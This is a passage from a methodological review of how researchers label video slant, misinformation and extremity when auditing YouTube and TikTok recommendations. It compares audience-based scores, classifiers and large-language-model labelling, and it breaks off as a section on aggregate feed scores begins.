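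Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one of the five groups, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then saved its home page and followed the up-next recommendations from a randomly chosen political video for 20 steps. The first video on the home page was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. The videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. Among the very-right videos that the very-right accounts received, the average slant rose from +0.77 to +0.79, which means the right-wing share of the landmarks followed rose from 88.5% to 89.5%. In *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, published by Tech Policy Press, Ribeiro cautioned readers about such findings because real users have different histories and don't blindly follow recommendations.

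*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, checks the scores by averaging the slant of each channel's 100 most popular videos and comparing the resulting ranking of channels with an established ranking of the same organisations' Twitter accounts. The rank correlation was 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both rankings use Twitter data and an average over 100 videos can be accurate even if many of the individual scores are wrong. The published version adds comparisons with human labels, including some for individual videos.

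When scored individually, popular videos from CNN and The Hill varied widely in slant, and some pro-Trump videos on CNN scored as right-wing. An audit that labels all of CNN as left would mislabel those videos.

### What Haroon's team counted as problematic

A high slant doesn't show that a video is harmful, so Haroon's team also counted recommendations of "problematic" channels. The team took these from lists of 4,150 channels in earlier studies and included Ribeiro's three communities and several of Ledwich's categories, among them White Identitarian, Conspiracy, Anti-SJW, Socialist and Religious Conservative.

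This definition is so broad that it puts Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and every socialist channel on the lists in the same group as white supremacists. Problematic channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, but these figures don't show how many of the channels were extremist. At least one problematic recommendation appeared for 36% of the accounts, which is consistent with the low rates at each step. Even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would give about a third of accounts at least one.

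The earlier researchers' lists also became less useful as the accounts moved away from well-known channels. At the first step, 38% of the recommended channels were on them, labelled either problematic or not, but by the twentieth only 22% were. Haroon and colleagues think this explains why the measured share of problematic channels fell after the tenth step, and that the true share is probably higher than they report.

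The initial rise is probably real, because falling coverage would push the measured share down. But it may have less to do with radicalisation than it seems. The trails started from videos by politicians, journalists and news outlets, none of them on problematic channels. Even random paths away from those channels would lead to some problematic ones.

### Placing videos on a line with Reddit

*Supplemental Appendix for Estimating the Ideology of Political YouTube Videos* (Lai, Brown and colleagues, 2023) also infers a video's leaning from its audience, but uses Reddit instead of Twitter. Reddit is divided into discussion groups called subreddits, many of them political, such as r/conservative. Users vote posts up or down, so conservatives probably like a video that has a high score in r/conservative.

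The team picked out 424 political subreddits by hand and used software to find similar ones. It then built a table with 74,038 YouTube videos as rows and 685 subreddits as columns. Each cell contains the logarithm of one plus the post's score, or zero if nobody posted the video there. The logarithm keeps a few very popular posts from dominating, because a score of 1,000 counts only about one and a half times as much as a score of 100.

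The next step, correspondence analysis, places videos close together if they are popular in the same subreddits. This invented table has three videos and three subreddits:

| | Left-wing subreddit | News subreddit | Right-wing subreddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Video B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Video C | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Every row and column adds up to 5, and the total is 15. If all the subreddits had the same tastes, every cell would contain 5 × 5 / 15, or about 1.67. Correspondence analysis measures how far each cell is from this expected value:

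s = (p − rc) / √(rc)

Here p is the cell's share of the grand total, r is its row's share and c is its column's share. For video A in the left-wing subreddit, p is 4/15 and rc is 1/9, so s is +0.47. In the right-wing subreddit, s is −0.33. Singular value decomposition then finds the line that captures the most of this variation. The line captures 80% of it and places video A at −0.98, B at 0 and C at +0.98.

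The calculation finds the largest difference between the subreddits without using the words "left" or "right", so the researchers have to check that this difference is political. Which end of the scale is positive is also arbitrary. When Lai's team repeated the analysis without up to a fifth of the posts or subreddits, the scores barely changed apart from their sign. One set came out almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of about −0.99 with the others.

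Most YouTube videos never appear on a political subreddit, so the team trained BERT, Google's language model, to predict the score from a video's title, description, tags and channel name. On videos kept out of the training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the Reddit scores and an average error of 0.295 on a scale about 3.4 wide. Some of this accuracy may come from the channel name, which gives the model a good first guess for any channel in the training data. Reporting the correlation within channels would show how well the model distinguishes between videos on the same channel.

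### Checking the Reddit scores against people

A high correlation with the Reddit scores doesn't show that those scores measure ideology. Lai's team therefore asked people which of two videos was more liberal or more conservative, and compared their answers with the Reddit scores for 1,194 pairs:

| Distance between the two scores | Agreement with the human coders |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 53% |
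| 0.25 to 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 68% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 76% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 83% |
| 2 to 3 | 89% |

Random guessing would agree half the time, so the scores are almost useless for ranking two similar videos but fairly good at distinguishing videos at opposite ends of the political scale. An auditor can use them to compare the average leaning of two feeds, provided the errors don't all lean one way, but they are much less suitable for showing that one video is slightly more extreme than the previous one.

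Other coders, usually three per video, sorted 937 videos into seven groups from very liberal to very conservative. They found this difficult, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.519. Among videos with exactly three coders, all three chose the same side or all three chose the middle for only 41%. Even coders who were given the same video twice did not always choose the same group.

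The correlation between the coders' average and the text-based scores was 0.66 for the 535 videos left after the team removed non-political videos and those with strong left-right disagreement. The correlation was 0.61 with the disputed videos included, as they would be in a real feed.

The team then looked at the 30 videos with the largest gap between the score and the coders' average. Coders had called six far-left videos conservative, often because the speakers attacked Joe Biden or Kamala Harris. Lai and colleagues judged that their method had the better label in most of the 30 cases. They may be right, but they were judging their own work. Outsiders who did not know which label came from the score and which from the coders would have been better judges.

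Survey participants' viewing records make it possible to check the scores without coders. Videos watched only by Democrats averaged −0.32, those watched only by Republicans averaged +0.46, and the 106 watched by both averaged almost exactly zero. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what each party's supporters watch, which is not quite the same as what is said in the videos.

### Classifying titles

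In *A Novel BERT-based Classifier to Detect Political Leaning of YouTube Videos*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) trained PoLYTC, a classifier that uses only a video's title to sort it into one of six classes: Far Left, Left, Center, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right. The method is fast and needs few resources because an auditor doesn't have to collect transcripts, tweets or Reddit posts.

The classifier was trained and tested on 10.2 million video titles, each labelled by channel rather than by individual video. Hosseinmardi's team had assembled the set for an earlier study by combining existing channel lists, including Ribeiro's and Ledwich's. The classifier therefore indirectly reproduces hand-made channel categories, including their mistakes.

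Like the misinformation classifiers, this classifier may have learned to recognise outlets, since many channels include their own name or a presenter's name in their titles. A test that splits a channel's titles between the training and test sets would not reveal this, and AlDahoul and colleagues do not mention keeping each channel's titles in one set.

They also tried the classifier on 15 news channels and compared the results with ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Each channel's most common label matched its rating for all five left-wing and all five right-wing channels. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the channels are well known and were probably in the training data. AllSides rates BBC News as centre, but the classifier labelled almost all its videos Left. A left-wing slant in nearly every title is unlikely, because the channel covers subjects such as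 floods, football and foreign elections. However, nearly all the titles include the words "BBC News". If the training data labelled the BBC as Left, the classifier could have learned to label any title containing those words Left. Repeating the test with outlet names removed from the titles would show whether this explains the result.

Overall accuracy was 75%, compared with 61% for labelling every video Center. The confusion matrix shows how the errors would change a measured feed:

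| Class | Share according to the channel labels | Share according to the classifier | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Left | 1.0% | 4.1% | 0.18 |
| Left | 12.9% | 15.8% | 0.55 |
| Center | 61.0% | 52.1% | 0.93 |
| Anti-Woke | 4.7% | 6.1% | 0.53 |
| Right | 11.7% | 12.3% | 0.60 |
| Far Right | 8.7% | 9.6% | 0.69 |

An auditor who counted the classifier's labels would report four times as much far-left content as the channel labels indicate. Most of the titles wrongly labelled Far Left came from Center channels. The researchers gave errors on rare classes more weight in training, which helps the classifier find the few far-left videos but also makes it use the label too often. Compared with the channel labels, the two left-wing classes together gain six percentage points and Right and Far Right gain less than two, so the errors alone would make a feed look more left-wing.

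The classifier labelled about 10% of Left titles as Right or Far Right, and about 11% of Right titles as Left or Far Left, although AlDahoul and colleagues write that it rarely confuses left and right. Some of these may not be errors, since the labels it is tested against come from channels, and a left-wing channel can post a right-wing video. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest training on labels for individual videos. Without such labels, the test can't show whether the classifier misjudged a video or correctly classified one that differs from the rest of its channel.

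### A conservative guest on a liberal channel

Suppose MSNBC, a liberal news channel, interviews a Republican senator and posts the video under the title "Senator defends border wall". The senator talks for ten minutes and the presenter barely objects.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Channel category | MSNBC's usual content | Left |
| Twitter audience, if conservatives share it approvingly | 45 right-wing landmarks, 15 left-wing | Right (+0.5) |
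| Twitter audience, if liberals share it to complain | 15 right-wing landmarks, 45 left-wing | Left (−0.5) |
| Title classifier | "Defends border wall" | Right, unless something in the title identifies MSNBC |

Lai's text model would probably put the video somewhere in the middle, because the topic is typical of conservative videos but the channel name is not.

The best label depends on what the auditor wants to know. The channel category is the right label for testing whether YouTube sends viewers to liberal news organisations. The audience score is more useful for testing whether YouTube shows people videos that their own side likes. None of these methods is good enough for testing whether liberals hear conservative arguments, because they all ignore what people in the video say. To test that, someone has to watch the video or label its transcript, perhaps with a large language model.

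The political leaning of videos in Lai's data varied more within mainstream news channels, such as ABC News and C-SPAN, than within strongly partisan ones. Channel labels are therefore least reliable for the channels that many ordinary viewers watch.

### Deciding whether a video is political

Before assigning a leaning, researchers have to decide which videos have one. A common shortcut is to use YouTube's "News & Politics" category. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) did this in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, then applied the same six political classes as PoLYTC. Only 3% of the videos recommended to new accounts were in the category. Of those, 51% were Center, 42% Left and 6% Right.

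Of 1,000 such recommendations, about 30 would be political videos, 13 of them Left and two Right. An auditor could accurately report either that left-wing videos are seven times as common as right-wing ones or that they make up 1.3% of the feed. Readers need both figures to judge how much a new user would notice the imbalance.

Limiting an audit to YouTube's "News & Politics" category also misses political videos in other categories. Ledwich and Zaitsev count late-night comedy shows as political if more than 30% of their content is about politics or culture, and group them with the centre-left media. If YouTube lists such a show under "Entertainment", the audit leaves it out, which makes the feed look less left-wing.

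Even political sources yield many non-political videos. Lai's coders examined 937 videos that had been popular on subreddits chosen for being political, and judged 278 of them (30%) to be non-political or unrelated to US politics. PoLYTC has no label for such videos, so it would give them a political leaning anyway.

### Using American labels in other countries

All these schemes use American politics as their standard. Ledwich and Zaitsev judged channels partly by how the channels reacted to events such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. Haroon's landmarks come from American politics, and Lai's line depends on how Reddit users, many of them American, divide into groups.

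In Lai's analysis of transcripts, the topics most typical of conservative videos included one about Brexit and the British Labour Party under Jeremy Corbyn, and another about leaders such as Justin Trudeau and Angela Merkel. This is probably because conservatives on Reddit often shared videos about these subjects. A model trained on such data could give a neutral British report about Corbyn a right-wing score just because it mentions him.

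An auditor in Britain would need British subreddits, or politicians whom British users follow, and would have to check again what the resulting scale measures. If a country's deepest division is over independence, religion or language, its most important political scale may not be left to right. Even in the United States, libertarians fit the left-right scale badly. Lai's method scored three libertarian videos as conservative that coders had labelled liberal.

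### Partisan and extreme videos

A video can be strongly partisan without being extreme. A campaign speech by a mainstream Republican could easily score +0.9 on Haroon's scale, because almost everyone who shares it follows other Republicans. A white nationalist's video might score lower if many opponents share it in protest. The score measures how one-sided the audience is, not whether the video contains violence, racism or conspiracy theories.

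In the 2022 version of its study, Haroon's team called the outermost groups "left" and "right", but argued that videos with more one-sided audiences were "more radical" and concluded that YouTube leads users to increasingly radical content. In the published version, the team called the same groups "very left" and "very right" and reported no meaningful increase in extremity. The measured increases were small in both versions and slightly smaller in the published one, so the data better support the later wording.

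Another approach is to define the extremes of the scale by rank. Megan Brown, one of Lai's co-authors, told Angwin, a journalist at The Markup, that in a study of "rabbit holes" her team used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ideology scores as thresholds. This avoids having to draw up a list of extremists, but a tenth of the videos used to set the thresholds will always fall outside them, even if every one of those videos is harmless.

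Broad categories cause similar confusion. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, a study of people's browsing found that 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel and 22.1% had watched one from the "Alternative Influence Network". That network ranges from white nationalists to ordinary conservatives and libertarians, so the larger figure is a poor measure of exposure to extremism.

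It would be clearer to give each video two labels, one for its leaning and one for whether it promotes violence, racial supremacy or some other specific harm. The second label needs a codebook and annotators who watch the video, as misinformation labels do. An auditor could then report separately how often YouTube recommends conservative videos and how often it recommends white supremacist ones.

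## Labelling videos with large language models

To label videos with a large language model, the auditor writes the codebook's definitions into a prompt, adds text from the video and asks for a label. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) calculate in *What Does the Model See?* that running a model on the text of 1,000 short news videos costs $0.09 to $0.27 at commercial prices, whereas Papadamou's team paid its crowd workers about $90 per 1,000 videos.

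### From a video to a label

Recent audits mostly follow the same steps:

1. The auditors save the title, description, hashtags and channel name.
2. Speech-recognition software, often OpenAI's Whisper, turns the sound into a transcript.
3. Some auditors also extract the on-screen text, or take still frames from the video and have a model describe them.
4. They put this material into a prompt with the category definitions and a fixed list of permitted answers.
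5. One model answers, or several do and the majority label wins.
6. People label a sample of the videos, and the auditors compare the two sets of labels.

The definitions in the prompt matter as much as those in a codebook for human annotators. Pecher and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each TikTok video's author, description, transcript and text stickers, and asked it to choose a topic (the one under audit, cooking or "other") and a stance. The only stances allowed were "support" and "oppose", so the model had to assign one of them even to a neutral news report.

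For US politics, the prompt defined "support" as "anything related to Trump, republicans, conservatives or any other right leaning content". Read literally, this includes videos attacking Trump, which the researchers wanted labelled "oppose". GPT-4.1 seems to have applied the intended meaning, because it labelled the stance correctly for 94% of the political test videos. But the prompt doesn't specify how to label a straightforward report of a Trump speech.

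This matters for one of the audit's main findings. Accounts that had watched equal numbers of videos from both sides received mostly "oppose" videos, about 85% of the political ones at the start and 90% at the end. If many of these were neutral news reports, the imbalance is partly a result of GPT-4.1 having no "neutral" label to give them. Adding that label would have shown how many there were.

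### What a transcript leaves out

A TikTok video might show ballots in a rubbish bin, with circus music, the caption "They said it was secure" and no speech. Its transcript would be empty or contain the words of a song. Pecher's prompt included text stickers, which would help if the uploader had added the caption with TikTok's own tool, but probably not if the caption was already part of the footage. Irony is also hard to recognise in a transcript, because a deadpan parody of a flat-earth lecture can use the same words as a real one.

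Pipal and colleagues measured how much such losses matter. They gave the same videos to six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as text only, as still frames with sound, as a video file, or as text and video together. The models were Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni, Nemotron-3 Nano Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5. The videos were 603 German-language TikTok news videos, 400 BitChute videos labelled for hate speech, and 650 sitcom clips labelled for sarcasm. They compared the models' answers with human labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which gives a rare category as much weight as a common one.

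| What the models had to recognise | Change to the input | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of footage, and whether a journalist is visible | Frames and sound instead of text | +0.36 on average |
| Voices other than the journalist's | Frames and sound instead of text | +0.12 on average |
| Hate speech | Sound removed from frames | −0.10 to −0.21 in all six models |
| Sarcasm | Sound removed from frames | −0.07 to −0.16 in three models |
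| Music | Sound removed from frames | −0.17 to −0.46 in four models |

Removing the sound also removes the spoken words, so the loss for hate speech doesn't show that tone of voice matters. No form of video scored more than 0.02 above the extracted text for hate speech. An auditor looking for false spoken claims may therefore lose little by using text instead of video. The loss is likely to be larger for videos that mislead through pictures or editing.

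A model that accepts sound may not use all of it. Both Gemma models transcribed English speech well, but when asked whether the first 30 seconds of news videos contained music, they labelled no more than 2% of the clips as containing it. Human coders had heard music somewhere in 72% of the full videos.

Some models also label videos better from text than from the video itself. On seven questions about the content of the news videos, such as whether a story was about conflict, the models scored 0.70 to 0.77 from video and 0.52 to 0.80 from text. Three models did better with video and three with text. Giving the models both inputs rarely helped, even though text and video led to different mistakes. The combination beat the better single input by 0.02 or more in only 14% of comparisons. An auditor therefore has to test which input works best for the chosen model and label.

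### Describing frames instead of transcribing speech

Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, analysed only the videos' images. They started from 500 Shorts about territorial disputes in the South China Sea and 500 on general subjects, and followed ten recommendations from each. Software selected the frames where the picture changed most noticeably to a human eye, reducing about 664,000 frames to 30,000, or fewer than three per video. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct wrote a caption for each frame. The researchers then used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how similar the videos were based on their frames and captions.

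The starting videos about the South China Sea were close together, while their recommendations were widely scattered. The general videos and their recommendations overlapped more. Cakmak and Agarwal interpret the difference as a sign of possible bias or filtering on sensitive topics. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is the choice of starting videos. The first group covered one subject and the second covered 15 categories, from pets to politics, so ordinary recommendations would look like a bigger departure from the first group. A better comparison would start from another narrow but harmless subject, such as sailing.

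The method measures changes of subject or visual style and does not label videos as misinformation or as left or right. The researchers did not check the captions against human descriptions, but captions like these could supplement the transcript in a labelling prompt, especially for videos without speech. Three frames may miss on-screen text that appears for two seconds, so capturing that text needs a separate step.

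### Examples in the prompt

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested whether language models could label the political leaning of videos. They used 1,000 videos from the 2023 YouTube audit that Haroon and Wojcieszak had worked on, split equally between liberal, neutral and conservative, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Given only the title, GPT-4o labelled 64% correctly, Mistral 7B 61% and Llama 2 13B 53%.

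They then added labelled examples to the prompt. For each video, software searched a labelled collection for titles that covered the same subjects, and took equal numbers from the three categories. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title | 64% |
| Title and channel name | 64% |
| Title, channel name and description | 71% |
| Title and 12 examples | 69% |
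| Title, channel name and 12 examples | 74% |

Mistral scored 61% with eight examples chosen in this way and 52% with eight chosen at random. GPT-4o reached 66% with eight examples when there were only 500 labelled videos to choose from, compared with 68% when there were 20,000. Labelling 500 videos by hand is realistic for most audits.

Adding the thumbnail lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64% to 35%, only slightly better than guessing. The drop may come from how the researchers combined the picture and text, so it is poor evidence that pictures are useless. It is also a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

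### Naming the channel

When the prompt included no examples, adding the channel name left GPT-4o's overall accuracy unchanged but changed many individual labels. GPT-4o labelled the CNN video "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" neutral when given only the title, and liberal when also given the channel name. It changed its label for "The yule log Christmas tradition" from neutral to conservative because the video came from Fox News.

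The yule log label could count as correct in this test, because the reference labels are based on the Twitter audience scores from the 2023 audit, and Fox News viewers probably share the channel's Christmas videos too. A channel name helps a model guess who will share a video, so higher accuracy here doesn't necessarily mean the model has judged the content better. A domain expert who labelled 561 of the videos agreed with GPT-4o on 79%, which suggests some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were errors in the Twitter labels.

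Haroon and colleagues also looked at videos whose leaning differed from that of their outlet:

| Videos | Title only | Channel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 neutral or conservative videos from liberal outlets | 63% | 47% | 66% |
| 21 neutral or liberal videos from conservative outlets | 45% | 0% | 0% |

With the channel name in the prompt, GPT-4o mislabelled all 21 videos from conservative outlets but still recognised two thirds of the exceptions from liberal outlets. If this pattern held in a larger sample, an audit would count nearly everything from Fox News as conservative but only some of the neutral videos from CNN as liberal, making the feed look more right-wing than it is. The samples are small and GPT-4o is an old model, so other models may behave differently.

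An auditor who wants to label videos by their content should leave the channel name out of the prompt and remove it from the title and transcript, where presenters often mention it.

### Tests on misleading videos

Most tests of newer models on video misinformation concern manipulated footage. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had professional editors alter real videos, for example by cutting out the start of a fight so that the victim looks like the attacker. They also used AI to swap faces, replace objects and insert invented scenes. They kept only the 222 videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not detect by viewing them.

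Nine models then searched the web for related footage and had to explain what was false in each video. Each video had three to five false points. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying 61% of all points and every point in 43% of the videos. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 58% of the points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56%. Three researchers with video-editing experience, who could also search, did roughly as well as the best models, identifying 57.5% of the points on a subset of 54 videos.

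The 43% is not an estimate of recall in an audit. The researchers chose videos that had already fooled two of the models, and they counted a detection only if the model explained everything wrong with the video, whereas an auditor needs only the right label. Many misinformation videos are also much easier to label, because they show a person making a well-known false claim to the camera.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7% of 60 authentic videos as manipulated, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each flagged 5%. Where manipulated videos are rare, even a 5% false positive rate would mean that most flagged videos are authentic. But 5% of 60 is three videos, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%.

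Models also make basic mistakes about what a video shows. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with questions about real and AI-generated videos. People answered 95% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 77% and GPT-5.2 76%. These models are from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Taking a vote

Suppose three models each label 85% of videos correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority label will be correct for 94% of videos. If they all make the same mistakes, it will be correct for only 85%. The models would then agree on every video, so an auditor who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in the labels even though voting had not improved them.

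In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok hides political videos from one side. They collected 2,753 videos from accounts that take a known side on US immigration enforcement, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a Claude Sonnet model voted on each video's relevance, topic and stance. Ibrahim had previously worked on an audit of TikTok during the 2024 US election that also used a three-model vote.

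Agreement between the models, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 for topic and 0.78 for stance but only 0.56 for relevance. The researchers then labelled 300 videos by hand. The models' majority vote on relevance was right for 91% of the 200 videos balanced by topic, side and language, and for 82% of the 100 videos where the models had disagreed about relevance.

An auditor can send split votes to a human annotator, but unanimous mistakes are harder to find because there is no disagreement to flag them. In Yu's test, none of the nine models identified more than 31% of the false points in any type of AI-generated edit, and most identified far fewer. Models often misidentified the invented scenes as real footage from somewhere else. Adding more models to a vote would not have fixed this. The only way to catch shared mistakes is to have people check some of the unanimous labels too.

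For their main analysis, Ibrahim and Girmay took each video's stance from the account that posted it and used the models only to decide which videos were on-topic. The models also labelled stance, and their labels matched the account's side for 93% of clearly partisan videos, with almost the same result in Arabic and English. Relying on the account is a sensible way to reduce the effect of labelling errors, but it only works if the auditor chooses the accounts in advance, because a For You page is full of accounts that nobody has classified.

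### Small changes in the prompt

The same model can give different results when the wording of its guidelines changes. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes software already used to moderate short videos. One version split the guidelines into separate rules and checked each video against them. For one type of content, this version had a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 47.5%, while a later version with reworked guidelines had a precision of 86.2% and a recall of 68.2%.

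The published scores imply that about half the test videos broke the rules. The earlier version of the prompt would have flagged about 26% of them and the later version about 40%. An auditor who revised a prompt between two audits could mistake such a difference for a change in the feed.

The tone of an instruction can also affect the labels. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, used GPT-4o to label comments as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and told it to classify boldly and decisively. This probably reduces how many comments it labels neutral. That did little harm in their study, which used the labels mainly to find videos with comments from both sides, but the instruction would be a poor choice for measuring how partisan a feed is.

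Even the order of the sound and the instruction can change a model's score. In Pipal's study, Gemma 4 12B scored 0.69 on the news questions when the sound came first and 0.76 when the instruction came first, which is the order Google's documentation recommends. Auditors could check how much their result depends on the prompt by running three or four reasonable prompts on the same videos and publishing the share that each one gives.

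### Political slant

A model may also treat the two parties differently, for example by recognising exaggeration more readily in Republican videos than in Democratic ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model correctly labels 98 of 100 left-leaning videos and 82 of 100 right-leaning ones, and labels the rest neutral. It is 90% accurate, but in a balanced feed it would label about a fifth more videos as left-leaning than as right-leaning.

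GPT-4o's errors on conservative outlets show that such a difference is possible, but they don't establish a general slant, because they depended on the channel name. Auditors can test for slant more directly by swapping the names of parties and politicians in real transcripts and running the model again. A model that treats the parties alike should give the mirror-image label. Some transcripts will make no sense after the swap, such as one in which a Republican praises an abortion ban, so the test works best with general attacks and praise.

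### Events after the training data

A model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Pecher's team used it to label videos that TikTok recommended in September 2025 and January 2026. This gap hardly matters for videos about the flat earth, but it matters more in politics, where a video may name a new scandal or official without making clear which side the video is on. The model may also label a true report as misinformation because the report contradicts what was true a year earlier.

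Web search helps with this, but it can also make labels less reliable. In Yu's test, GPT-5.5 did best with six rounds of searching, and further rounds brought in irrelevant results that caused errors. Search results also change, so the same model may label a video differently a month later. When labelling old videos, the model may find evidence that wasn't available when the video came out. Auditors should therefore record the search results with each label, along with the date and other evidence.

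### Models that change or disappear

Companies update and eventually withdraw the models they host, so an auditor who repeats a measurement a year later may have to use a different model. This creates the same problem as comparing labels from Hussein's and Tomlein's annotators. Ibrahim and Girmay name GPT-4o but give no version numbers for Gemini or Claude Sonnet, so nobody can reproduce the models' vote exactly.

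Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and reuse the same version, but its labels still vary a little between runs. When Pipal's team ran its six models again on 50 videos with identical settings, between 97.3% and 99.8% of the labels were the same. Two human annotators usually agree much less often. But for a category that makes up 1% of a feed, a change in 2% of the labels could noticeably alter the result.

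Auditors who prefer a hosted model can keep a fixed set of a few hundred human-labelled videos and run every new version of the model on it. If the new version flags more of these videos than the old one did, part of any rise in flagged videos in the feed may come from the change of model.

### Testing on videos from the feed

Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos. It got the topic right for 95% to 98% and the stance right for 90% to 100%, depending on the subject. But the researchers found the videos by searching TikTok with simple phrases, and they acknowledge that they may have missed less straightforward ones. They also used these videos to choose among nine models and various prompts, and reported the scores of the best combination, which would probably score slightly lower on new videos.

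The stance scores are based on only 50 videos per subject. An accuracy of 94% for US politics means three errors, and with so few videos the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

The vaccine results show that testing a model on other videos may reveal little about its accuracy in the feed. In the test, 5% of the vaccine labels were wrong, and all the topic errors were false positives. At that rate, GPT-4.1 would have wrongly flagged about 500 of the 10,003 videos that TikTok recommended to the vaccine accounts, but it flagged only 121 in total. The false-positive rate must therefore have been much lower in the feed, probably because most recommended videos had nothing to do with health. The test can't show whether nearly all of the 121 labels were right or most were wrong, but someone could have checked by watching the videos in an afternoon.

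A test set should come from the feed, but a simple random sample contains too few rare cases. If 1.2% of the feed is about vaccines, a random sample of 350 videos will include about four on the topic. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes around 60 true cases, which would mean labelling about 5,000 videos. Checking all the flagged videos and a random sample of the rest, as Papadamou's team did, is more efficient.

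Suppose people confirm 110 of the 121 flagged videos, then watch a random 1,000 of the 9,882 unflagged ones and find two about vaccines. The model's precision is 91%. It has probably missed about 20 vaccine videos in the whole feed, so its recall is about 85%. Because the estimate of missed videos depends on two cases, recall could be as low as 61% or as high as 98%. The auditor can then decide whether labelling more of the unflagged videos is worth the effort.

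The people who make the reference labels should watch the video with sound, even if the model received only a transcript. If they also work from the transcript, they will miss the same things as the model, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy. They should label each video before seeing the model's answer. Preparing them for difficult cases also helps. *TikStance* (2026), a labelled collection of political conversations on TikTok, trained its 12 annotators to handle sarcasm, quotations, emojis and party slogans, and had three people label each item.

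Some validations don't provide error rates. For *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), 20 German speakers rated 100 videos that had been labelled by software, including a language model. Their ratings differed significantly between videos with different labels, and agreement among the raters ranged from 0.345 to 0.895 depending on the characteristic they were rating. A significant difference shows that the labels are better than random, but not how many are wrong.

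A good accuracy score also does not guarantee a good estimate of the share of videos in a category. Pipal and colleagues compared each model's share with the human coders' share. Even when they chose the input with the highest macro-F1 for each model, the two shares differed by more than ten percentage points in 45% of cases. Auditors can correct a share statistically, but only if they know the error rates for each topic and party in their own feed.

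### Compared with crowd workers

There is a good case for using language models instead of crowd workers, at least for text. Pipal and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on several political labelling tasks, and another in which GPT-4 matched or beat experts on political tweets. In Yan and Wu's test on 100 TikTok comments, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.79 with the agreed human labels, while the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.78 with each other. This comparison slightly favours the model because agreed labels are more consistent than a single annotator's, an issue that also arises in Allen's comparison of crowds with fact-checkers.

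Crowd workers' labels can also be a low standard for judging a model, since Papadamou's workers hardly agreed with one another. Some of Resnick's raters looked for evidence, and a model without web search has not been shown to be able to replace raters who do that.

The results for video are less favourable. Of 252 comparisons between Pipal's six models and the human labels for the news videos, only 12% reached an alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for cautious conclusions. On six of the seven questions, no model matched the agreement that two trained coders had achieved. These models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the largest commercial models may well do better, but an auditor would have to test that on the videos being labelled.

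An auditor can prompt a model to imitate liberal and conservative labellers in place of a politically balanced crowd, but would then have to check the model's labels against real people's.

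## Turning labelled videos into one figure for a feed

Once the videos have labels, the auditor still has to choose a formula, and the same labels can produce quite different headlines. The usual formulas give each video a value x, which is 1 if the video promotes misinformation, −1 if it debunks it and 0 if it is neutral:

- **The share of promoting videos** is the number of videos with x = 1, divided by the number of videos n.
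- **The normalised score** is the average of all the values, so it runs from −1 to +1.
- **SERP-MS**, the search engine results page misinformation score, is an average that gives more weight to videos near the top of the list:

SERP-MS = [sum over all ranks r of xᵣ × (n − r + 1)] / [n(n + 1)/2]

In a list of ten, the first video has a weight of 10 and the last a weight of 1. The weights add up to 55, which is 10 × 11 / 2, so ten promoting videos score exactly 1. (One text version of the election audit by Juneja and colleagues has lost the division by 2, which would halve every score. The published paper has it.)

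Take a list of ten with a promoting video at rank 1, debunking videos at ranks 9 and 10, and neutral videos in between:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of promoting videos | 1 / 10 | 10% |
| Normalised score | (1 − 1 − 1) / 10 | −0.10 |
| SERP-MS | (10 − 2 − 1) / 55 | +0.13 |

An auditor could truthfully report that a tenth of the list promotes misinformation, that the list leans towards debunking, or that it leans towards misinformation.

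### Letting debunking cancel misinformation

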